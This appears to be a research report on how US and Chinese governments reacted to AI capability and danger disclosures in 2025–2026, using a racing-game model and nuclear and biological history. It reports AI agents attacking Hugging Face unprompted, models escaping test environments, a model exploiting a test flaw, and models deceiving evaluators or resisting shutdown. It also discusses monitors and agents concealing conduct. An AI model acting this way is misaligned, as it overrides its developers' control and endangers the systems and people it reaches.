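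A rival might still expect to solve the control problem, partly because of OpenAI's own findings. The company had run the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This suggests that developers can curb the misbehaviour while keeping much of the skill. The finding may also make the disclosure more tempting to rivals, because those who believe it will think the model less dangerous and more valuable. However, the finding comes from OpenAI's own test, and a model that behaves well there may not do so elsewhere.

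In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If agents get better at hiding what they do, developers will catch only those that are skilled enough to cause harm but not to conceal it. A hazard warning would then suggest an upper limit on the system's skill as well as a lower one.

### AI research automation

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its model Claude was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records and rated tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.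 It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

The index does not show how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

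Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that companies have no standard method for making these measurements and that an AI system may be a poor judge of AI work. METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that a survey of model use revealed little about the overall risk. It added that the company had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully. A foreign government should therefore take little comfort from the statement that Claude is not fully autonomous.

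It would also struggle to check the claims from outside. Public tests can measure some of the skills involved. In one test, which asks AI systems to reproduce published research, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But such tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up a company's own research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the American research centre CSET, concluded that evidence on automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

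The advantage and the danger both come from using AI to improve AI. Human researchers are slow, so a laboratory gains most when its systems can design, train and test the next model with little human help. That model can then do the next round of research faster, and a small lead can grow. But the researchers whose work the systems take over are also the people who would notice if something went wrong. A model with an aim its developers did not intend could pass it on to its successor through code or training data that nobody had read closely. Safety researchers would also have less time to study each model before the next one arrived. A laboratory could have people review every step, but it would lose some of the speed that makes automation valuable.

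Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported Anthropic's view that this trend could help laboratories build more capable models faster and also make those models harder to understand or control. Anthropic's disclosure gave much better evidence of the first effect than of the second. A foreign government could see Claude's share of the work and how quickly it had risen. On danger, it learned that safety work had received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August. Some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless. Neither figure shows how likely the company is to lose control of its systems.

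### The racing test for a mixed report

A mixed report changes both sides of the racing test. In the running example, suppose a report raises r from 0.02 to 0.05 and V from 100 to 200, while a stays at 0.3 and D at 1,000. The rival still races because its expected gain of 60 exceeds its expected loss of 50.

To reverse this, the report would have to raise r above 0.06. Restraint is better when r exceeds a × V / D, so with these numbers every additional 100 in V raises the threshold by 0.03. The rival already expected to gain one and a half times as much as it lost, so a report that doubles V has to more than triple r to make restraint better.

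| What the rival concludes | r | V | Expected gain from racing | Expected loss from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.02 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Racing |
| Only the danger is greater | 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Restraint |
| Danger and value are both greater | 0.05 | 200 | 60 | 50 | Racing |
| The same, with stronger evidence of danger | 0.07 | 200 | 60 | 70 | Restraint |
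| The same as the third row, but the ability is hard to control | 0.05 | 150 | 45 | 50 | Restraint |

The last row shows why control matters so much to a rival's decision. The danger is no greater than in the third row, but the rival changes its choice because it sees less use in agents that might choose their own targets. Any value below about 167 would have the same effect.

A rival may also believe a report's claim about the ability more readily than its claim about the danger. It might accept that the ability exists, because it can test similar models of its own, but suspect that the sender has exaggerated the danger to slow it down. If it accepts only half of the rise in r, its estimate is 0.035 and its expected loss is 35, well below the expected gain of 60. If the report also convinces it that the ability is easier to get, so that a rises to 0.4, the expected gain is 80, and r would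 have to exceed 0.08 for the expected loss to be greater.

Of the three disclosures, the Hugging Face accounts had the best chance of raising r enough. They described misbehaviour that had already happened in the kind of agents that Chinese companies also build, and gave those companies something specific to look for. The research index had less chance because Anthropic could quantify the work Claude was leading but not the risk of losing control of Claude.

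## How China and the United States responded to each other's AI disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Chinese officials learned of two alarming American AI systems within a few months. Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, mainly showed an American advantage. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also showed skill, but it was much stronger evidence of loss of control. These two cases are the closest thing to a real test of whether states compete more when they learn of a rival's AI abilities and become more cautious when they learn of a danger.

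Chinese reactions to the two kinds of disclosure differed roughly as expected. A Chinese company built a rival to Mythos, while regulators responded to the risks from agents with new safeguards. Those safeguards do not count as restraint under the racing test, because they cover how developers control their agents and do not require developers to slow down in building better ones.

### Mythos and the fear of being left out

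Most Chinese technology writers believed Anthropic when it announced Mythos in April. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described their mood as slightly grudging respect and said few observers loudly doubted the company's claims. One anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it made sense for Anthropic to give big companies access first so they could start strengthening their defences.

Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about which companies had access to Mythos. Anthropic shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing, which left out Chinese security firms. The analysts noted that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies rely on widely used software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could repair those flaws quickly, while Chinese firms would have to find them without help and develop the technology themselves. In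 the racing test, this disadvantage makes being behind worse and so raises the value of leading.

By late June, Chinese security firms and leading universities were building AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews. The security company 360 went furthest in public, unveiling Tulongfeng, which searches for software weaknesses, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. At an industry conference, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not let the United States alone have such a capability. He said that without an equivalent, Chinese networks would face "one-way transparency".

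According to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, 360 claimed that its AI had found more than 3,400 weaknesses and that Chinese authorities had confirmed over 100 of them. Even if these figures are right, they do not show that the tool can carry out a long attack by itself, as Mythos did in British tests. Zhou's company also sells security products, so he had a commercial reason to make the American threat sound large.

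Chinese officials feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They also resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. The report said they were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first, and that they wanted a "win-win" tone at the AI talks planned before the September summit.

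State Security Minister Chen Yixin made some of these concerns public on 13 September in the magazine of China's internet regulator. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities but did not claim that anyone had used either against China. The first of his six risks was that hostile forces would use AI-generated propaganda to threaten China's political security, and the second was cyberattack. The list, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* quotes at length, also includes leaks of secrets, American technology controls and the growing role of AI in war.

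Most of Chen's remedies were defensive. He called for stronger Communist Party leadership, a platform for monitoring AI risks, and prompt repair of weaknesses. The opening of his article (English translation in Cowhig, 2026) also called for China to rely on itself in AI and mobilise resources nationwide. Chen presented this as Xi Jinping's existing policy, so it is poor evidence of a reaction to Mythos.

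Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said that Beijing saw AI safety in terms of rivalry and not as a shared humanitarian mission, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Chen's concern with what Mythos could do to China supports that reading. But China's overall reaction to the model included defence, threats of sanctions, an interest in talks and an attempt to build an equivalent.

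### The Hugging Face attack and China's rules for agents

*Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, covered the Hugging Face attack prominently on 29 August, three days after OpenAI and outside investigators published their accounts. It repeated OpenAI's description of the attack as a warning to the world, without treating the warning as a trick, and stressed that nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. It said safety research could no longer avoid the question of how to detect such behaviour in time. ChinaTalk, which translated the article, found its language strong but neutral and noted that it proposed no policies.

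Other Chinese coverage was more patriotic. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". Xinhua wrote that a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had "saved the day" at Hugging Face, although Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. One Chinese cybersecurity think tank concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence, which gave readers who agreed little reason to worry about Chinese systems.

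Zhou Hongyi of 360 commented on both Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, so we can compare one person's responses to the two. He had wanted China to have an equivalent of Mythos. After the attack, he wanted developers to set hard limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access, with an automatic cut-off for abnormal behaviour. This contrast fits the simple claim. However, a danger can also be a reason to build more AI. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, concluded from the attack that defenders must use AI to fight AI.

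The clearest official response came on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside (Channel NewsAsia, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Wang's description closely matches the Hugging Face attack, detailed accounts of which had appeared six days earlier.

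China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, followed on 14 September with a new version of the national safety framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface notes that AI was showing a tendency to speed up its own development, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology might outrun human control. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an appendix on managing agents says developers should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it. The framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

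The framework is non-binding guidance, but China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety. It would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI.

This suggests that Chinese regulators took the danger seriously but did not want to slow down because of it. In the same framework, TC260 called promoting AI innovation the first priority. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one of the officials and experts explaining the framework praised China's supervised trials for giving innovators room to make and correct mistakes. The report did not mention the Hugging Face attack.

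The racing test can explain this. A rival that believes a warning may still keep racing if it decides that better safeguards will sufficiently lower r, the danger its own racing adds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, as happened with climate policy. On that view, an accident at an American company can have only a limited effect on what China does.

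### The September appeals for a slower pace

Chinese state media were much more hostile when American executives asked the industry to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him within hours. Two days later, *China Daily* called the appeals "a coordinated play".

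Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a *China Daily* editorial rejecting an American plan that left China out. The newspaper accused the executives behind the plan of trying to hold back China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said that China and the United States "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and described the planned AI dialogue as an opportunity to do so.

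Chinese readers had good reason to be suspicious of Amodei. In the same essay in which he warned of a shared danger, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The model of early warnings predicts that laboratories that seem to exaggerate a danger can lose trust in everything they share, and Amodei was explicit about his interest in holding China back.

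On the day of the editorial, however, TC260 released the framework, which also warned about AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* noted that Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for caution. So one Chinese state body endorsed a concern raised by the same Americans a state newspaper attacked.

China's foreign ministry also changed its tone. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day, he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

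Chinese officials also had little reason to think that the United States would slow down. On 13 September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A day later, he called worries about AI safety a "hoax", and his remarks reached Chinese readers through *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) in the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times*. The tabloid also argued in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Restraint at the companies' own expense might have made the warning believable, but this coverage gave readers no sign of it.

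Beijing's response to the September appeals may understate how seriously it would take an official warning from Washington, because the appeals came from private companies that the US president was publicly contradicting.

### Huawei's argument for catching up

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave a different reason for not slowing down. He told reporters in Shanghai in mid-September that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might therefore perceive risks Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, the fullest account in English, also reports his next remark, that "we need to strike a balance between driving AI development and managing AI risk".

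In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) wrote that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report. Xu did not say that the Americans were lying or that China should ignore safety.

If Xu is right, a warning of danger could encourage a rival that is behind to develop its AI further rather than deter it, because the rival can check the warning only by doing so. The rival might also need to have a dangerous model to learn how to control one.

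Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thought neither country should respond by speeding up. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times, she pointed out that Chinese AI had already shown worrying behaviour. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-written a paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a flaw in a test environment. Neither is nearly as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but both suggest that Chinese developers could study the problem now.

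Xu's employer, Huawei, is China's main domestic supplier of computing equipment for training advanced AI, so it gains if developers build larger models. Xu spoke as a businessman, and nothing in the reports suggests he was speaking for the government.

### American reactions to DeepSeek and Moonshot

The United States reacted to DeepSeek's R1 much as the simple claim predicts. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download it, so Americans could check its performance themselves. A week later, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he said had to focus on competing to win. Many other Americans called for racing harder, a reaction that Goldstein and Salib argued against.

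Calls to race don't prove that anyone sped up. The day after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. They must have prepared it well before R1's release, so it shows how fast American companies were already moving.

Kimi K3, released by Moonshot, revealed both an ability and a danger. It reportedly rivalled the best American models. In August, it also bypassed a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke attributed the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. Both accounts could be right if Frontier Security used the institute's software, but neither article explains the difference.

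After Moonshot's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures". Trump was considering tighter controls on AI but worried that they might cause America to "come in second to China". In their reported remarks, Bessent and Trump talked about the competition and did not mention the breach.

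This suggests that when one system reveals both an ability and a danger, officials may respond mainly to the ability. But the comparison is rough, because the breach happened in a test and had no victim, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing reported it to Washington as a warning.

American politicians also put competition first when the danger came from American AI systems. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Bessent wanted developers held accountable for what they made but also stressed staying ahead.

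The American response to powerful cyber models was more cautious about access. An executive order on 2 June provided for the government to get access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That month, developers also had to withdraw some models for national security reasons, according to The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. Reaching an AI capability that reveals a strategic advantage can therefore make a country more careful about who else gets it. A rival may see this as another attempt to keep it behind, as Chinese officials reportedly saw their exclusion from Mythos.

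### Other causes of the same responses

The order of events makes it hard to credit any one disclosure with a change in policy.

| Date | Disclosure or appeal | Government action or statement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | – | China's first safety framework includes a loss-of-control scenario |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Trump calls it a wake-up call |
| September 2025 | – | China's second framework makes preventing loss of control a principle |
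| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | – |
| May 2026 | – | China issues guidelines for AI agents |
| June 2026 | – | Washington cuts off foreign access to Mythos |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Xi says AI should always remain under human control |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish accounts of the attack; Kimi K3 bypasses a test environment | – |
| 1–14 September 2026 | American executives appeal for a slower pace | Wang, Chen and TC260 issue their warnings |
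| 23–25 September 2026 | – | Xi visits the United States |

China was worried about loss of control long before the attack. The 2024 framework raised the possibility of AI competing with people for control. By October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese roadmap for AI standards.

The framework's timing was also routine. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) dates the first version to 9 September 2024, and the second came out a year later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released the third at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The third version runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, and 26 organisations helped write it, so much of the text probably existed before the detailed accounts of the attack came out in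 late August.

Any effect of the attack would most likely appear in the material on agents, one of the main additions to the 2025 version, but the evidence is weak even there. Three Chinese agencies had already issued guidelines for agents in May, which named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. Chinese companies were also putting many more agents into use, which would have justified new rules even without an accident in America. Wang's statement on 1 September is the most likely to be a direct response, because its wording is so specific.

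It is similarly unclear how much Mythos influenced China. Leaked documents that surfaced earlier in 2026 appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, possibly with AI. If the documents are genuine, China's interest in automated cyber offence did not depend on Anthropic's example. Chinese calls for "AI security" can also partly be calls for independence from American technology, since TC260 listed supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI.

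Chen's article and the new framework both appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit, which had AI on its agenda. Gao thought the article drew a red line before the talks. A government about to enter such talks has reasons to sound both responsible and unafraid, so its public statements may not reflect its private beliefs.

### Public news and private warnings

All of these reactions were to public news. Beijing could respond either better or worse to a confidential notification.

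Public news puts a government under pressure from its own media and companies. The patriotic hashtags about the Hugging Face attack and Zhou's speech about a cyber nuclear weapon both had a domestic audience. Chinese cybersecurity shares rose for several days in mid-September, with one company gaining as much as 10 per cent on the 15th, so some investors evidently expected more spending on cyber defence. If the United States had told Beijing about Mythos privately, Chinese officials could have repaired important networks without having to look strong in public. They could also have started a programme to build an equivalent without outsiders knowing.

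Public disclosure also allows independent checks, such as the British tests of Mythos and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A private message might come without such checks, so Beijing would probably trust it less.

These events show that Chinese state institutions do not dismiss every warning from an American company, since *Science and Technology Daily* took OpenAI's seriously. They also show that credible news of a shared danger does not reliably lead a rival to slow down. But they do not establish how much either country's pace changed. Measuring that would require figures such as Chinese developers' spending on training before and after each disclosure, and public statements are a poor substitute.

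It may also be too early to see restraint. China has delayed AI products on safety grounds before. In 2023, its companies held back chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules, and released many of them once the rules took effect in August. The draft standard for agents could cause similar delays if it requires new systems to pass safety tests before release, although companies could go on training stronger models in the meantime.

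## What nuclear, biological and chemical history shows

Nobody outside the two governments yet knows what American and Chinese officials said in private about the AI disclosures of 2025 and 2026. Some records of such discussions about older weapons are now open, so historians can compare what advisers told a government with what it then did, though the records seldom show why it did so.

### The Soviet atomic test and the American hydrogen bomb

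The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than most American officials expected. Moscow did not announce the test, but American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. The United States already knew that such weapons worked, having dropped two in 1945, but it now learned that it had lost its monopoly.

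The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it on 30 October. They thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, and expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

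Six of them wrote that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They thought everyone would be better off if no country proved such a weapon could work, at least until world opinion changed. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspections, existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

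The six advisers also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb, and that the United States could use its large stock of atomic bombs to answer an attack. In terms of the racing test, they thought being behind would do the country little harm. The same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose competition in general.

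Truman rejected their advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go on, though nobody yet knew how to build one. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any weapon of this type was feasible. The United States sped up work on a weapon that neither it nor the Soviet Union had demonstrated, mostly because it feared what the Soviets might do next.

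Proof that a hydrogen bomb was feasible later mattered to Oppenheimer, who had opposed building one. After the physicist Edward Teller found a way to make the bomb work in 1951, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets were bound to build one too, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

Truman had reasons for his decision besides the Soviet test. In a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission wrote that the question had "a long history". American scientists had been working slowly on the Super since 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the communist advance in China, all of which had alarmed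 Washington by the end of 1949. Still, the advisers met only five weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test. The test probably explains the timing of the decision, but the United States might well have built the bomb without it.

American restraint might not have stopped the Soviets from pursuing a hydrogen bomb either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs knew of the early American work on the bomb, then called the Super, and had been passing what he knew to the Soviets.

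### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of four to six megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was about fourteen, according to a newspaper account cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Bravo showed the rest of the world that one bomb could spread dangerous fallout over hundreds of kilometres, and that the Americans had a hydrogen bomb they could use as a weapon.

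The US government had meant to reveal very little about the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but the secret came out when a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, returned to port with a sick crew and fallout on board. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* describes the press conference that followed, at which Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a generally misleading account but alarmed the public by admitting how large such bombs could be. The commission published measurements of the fallout in February 1955.

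Soviet scientists used those measurements to work out what was in the bomb. A declassified Soviet report by Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb Detonated*, sets out the method:

- The Americans had published radiation doses at six distances from the explosion. Emanuel estimated the wind speed from a magazine article and checked it against the time that ash took to reach the Japanese boat.
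- He scaled up measurements from a small Soviet atomic test to predict the fallout from a half-megaton atomic trigger. At 300 kilometres, the predicted dose was 23 times smaller than the real one.
- He then supposed that nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, had produced all fourteen megatons. That is 28 times as much fission, and it brought the prediction close to the American figures.

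Emanuel concluded that the bomb contained a large amount of fissile material. The Americans had published the doses to explain a danger, and a rival's weapons scientists used them to infer design information. In Bostrom's terms, this was a data hazard. The harm was limited because the physicist Joseph Rotblat had already published much the same conclusion in a British journal.

The Soviet Union kept developing hydrogen bombs. Shortly after Bravo, Andrei Sakharov's team dropped its "layer cake" design in favour of radiation implosion, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested a 1.6-megaton bomb of this kind on 22 November 1955, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response*.

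Fallout also led to calls for a test ban, starting with one from the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in April 1954. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground. They dealt with most of the fallout without giving up the weapons, much as Chinese regulators in 2026 tightened control over AI agents without asking developers to slow down.

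The Soviet programme was under way before Bravo. Its layer-cake bomb, tested in August 1953, yielded almost half a megaton and was small enough for an aircraft to drop, according to Physics Today (2017). Atomic Archive's *Advancements in Bomb Construction* reports that Bravo showed the Soviets how far the Americans had got, but treats the later Soviet design as independent. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* is more sceptical, noting that several Russian physicists came up with Teller's idea at the same time, three years after he did, and that the Soviets had a record of nuclear espionage. Emanuel's report can't explain how they got the idea, because he finished it only three months before the 1955 test.

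On 12 March 1954, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization". This was a striking change from the official line that only capitalism would perish, as TIME's *Facing the Facts* noted. The speech is an apparent sign of Soviet caution, but it can't have been a reaction to the news about the fishing boat's crew, because the boat didn't reach port until two days later. Malenkov spoke after Bravo, so he may have been reacting to hydrogen bombs in general. He returned to the old line within weeks, under pressure from colleagues.

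### Nuclear winter

In late 1983, Carl Sagan and other American scientists warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block out the sun. In the main scenario of their study, temperatures on land stayed below freezing for about three months. Few historical warnings come as close to revealing only a danger, since the harm would extend far beyond the countries at war and the finding gave governments no new weapon.

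The scientists who warned of nuclear winter published openly, so both superpowers learned of the danger at the same time. Soviet scientists soon announced that they had confirmed it, but *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment by the CIA and other American intelligence agencies, found that their work relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models.

The agencies did not expect this research alone to change Soviet nuclear policy. They thought the evidence had not yet convinced Soviet leaders, who also saw no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response. The second reason resembles the RAND model discussed earlier, in which a rival that accepts a danger still needs to expect restraint from the other side. The agencies acknowledged that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

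They also thought Moscow was using the theory to turn Western opinion against new American weapons. The suspicion was plausible because, according to Knoblauch (2014), the Soviet government publicised nuclear winter abroad while refusing to inform its own citizens about it, and prosecuted Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who campaigned on the subject.

American officials also studied nuclear winter. A 1983 study at the Livermore weapons laboratory projected that land could cool by up to 30°C, according to a text republished by Portside (2024). Captions in a National Security Archive document collection (2022) refer to a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing on "atmospheric trauma" in February 1984. In 1985, consultants told the Pentagon that evacuating cities would not necessarily improve people's long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of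 a Nuclear Winter*. That February, President Reagan cited nuclear winter as a reason nobody could win a nuclear war, in a clip shown by Retro Report.

Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter changed policy. Lawrence Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy, and that the Reagan administration used it to argue for deterrence and missile defence. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, credits the theory with more influence, especially in the Soviet Union. Knoblauch, reviewing that article, accepts its conclusion that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, listened.

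Gorbachev himself supported this view, saying in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia* (2000) that the knowledge that a nuclear war would bring a nuclear winter "was a great stimulus to us". He and Reagan signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But he made the remark more than a decade later, when he headed an environmental organisation, in answer to a question that linked disarmament with the environment.

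Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes several other motives. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and could not do so while paying for an arms race. Before his 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already "at the limit of our capabilities". The Chernobyl nuclear accident had happened that April, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev knew about the nuclear winter report when he took office in 1985, but his boldest moves came after Chernobyl. An accident at home probably did more to change Soviet minds than a climate model, though the leaders it affected already wanted to disarm for other reasons.

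Another reason not to expect much from the nuclear winter studies is that the danger came from fighting a nuclear war. A government could build more warheads without coming any closer to a nuclear winter, provided it believed they would deter an attack. In the racing test, the studies raised D, the loss in a disaster, but not necessarily r, the chance of disaster that racing adds. Each atmospheric test, by contrast, released fallout, and governments eventually restricted those tests. Loss of control over AI is more like fallout in this respect, because an AI system can escape control while its developers are still training or testing it.

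Fear of nuclear winter might also have shifted the competition to other weapons and forces. The 1984 assessment suggested that the Soviets could turn to more accurate warheads with lower yields, to conventional forces, or even to genetically engineered biological weapons.

### The al-Qaeda memo

A warning about biological weapons reportedly gave al-Qaeda the idea of making them. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief, Mohammed Atef, that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. The journalist Peter Bergen printed the passage in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, and the web page *4/15/1999* reproduces it.

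Al-Qaeda would have learned of these concerns from public sources, since nobody in the West was trying to notify it. The memo came to light after the American invasion of Afghanistan. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, a Combating Terrorism Center article, reports that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they had been stolen from Atef's office. It also dates Zawahiri's message to 15 April 1999 and cites Cullison's original reports.

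Zawahiri and Atef started a chemical and biological programme in May 1999, after reading Western biomedical books. They called it "al-Zabadi", Arabic for yogurt, and gave it a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The programme became more ambitious, and according to the Belfer Center, Zawahiri personally ran a project to develop anthrax for a mass-casualty attack on the United States.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda did not need prompting from Western officials to take an interest in such weapons. According to Harmouch (2026), its leaders had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years before the September 2001 attacks, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. In trial testimony excerpted in The New York Review of Books, Jamal al-Fadl, who had left the group by 1996, discussed chemical weapons that its members had allegedly been involved with in Sudan. The Jamestown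 Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that the biological programme may have grown out of frustration with a stalled nuclear one.

Zawahiri could still have been telling the truth. People in the West had publicly worried about bioterrorism for much of the 1990s, and he did not say when the group first noticed. But he was also writing to a colleague whose support he needed, and pointing to the enemy's fear of these weapons was a good way to argue for trying to get them.

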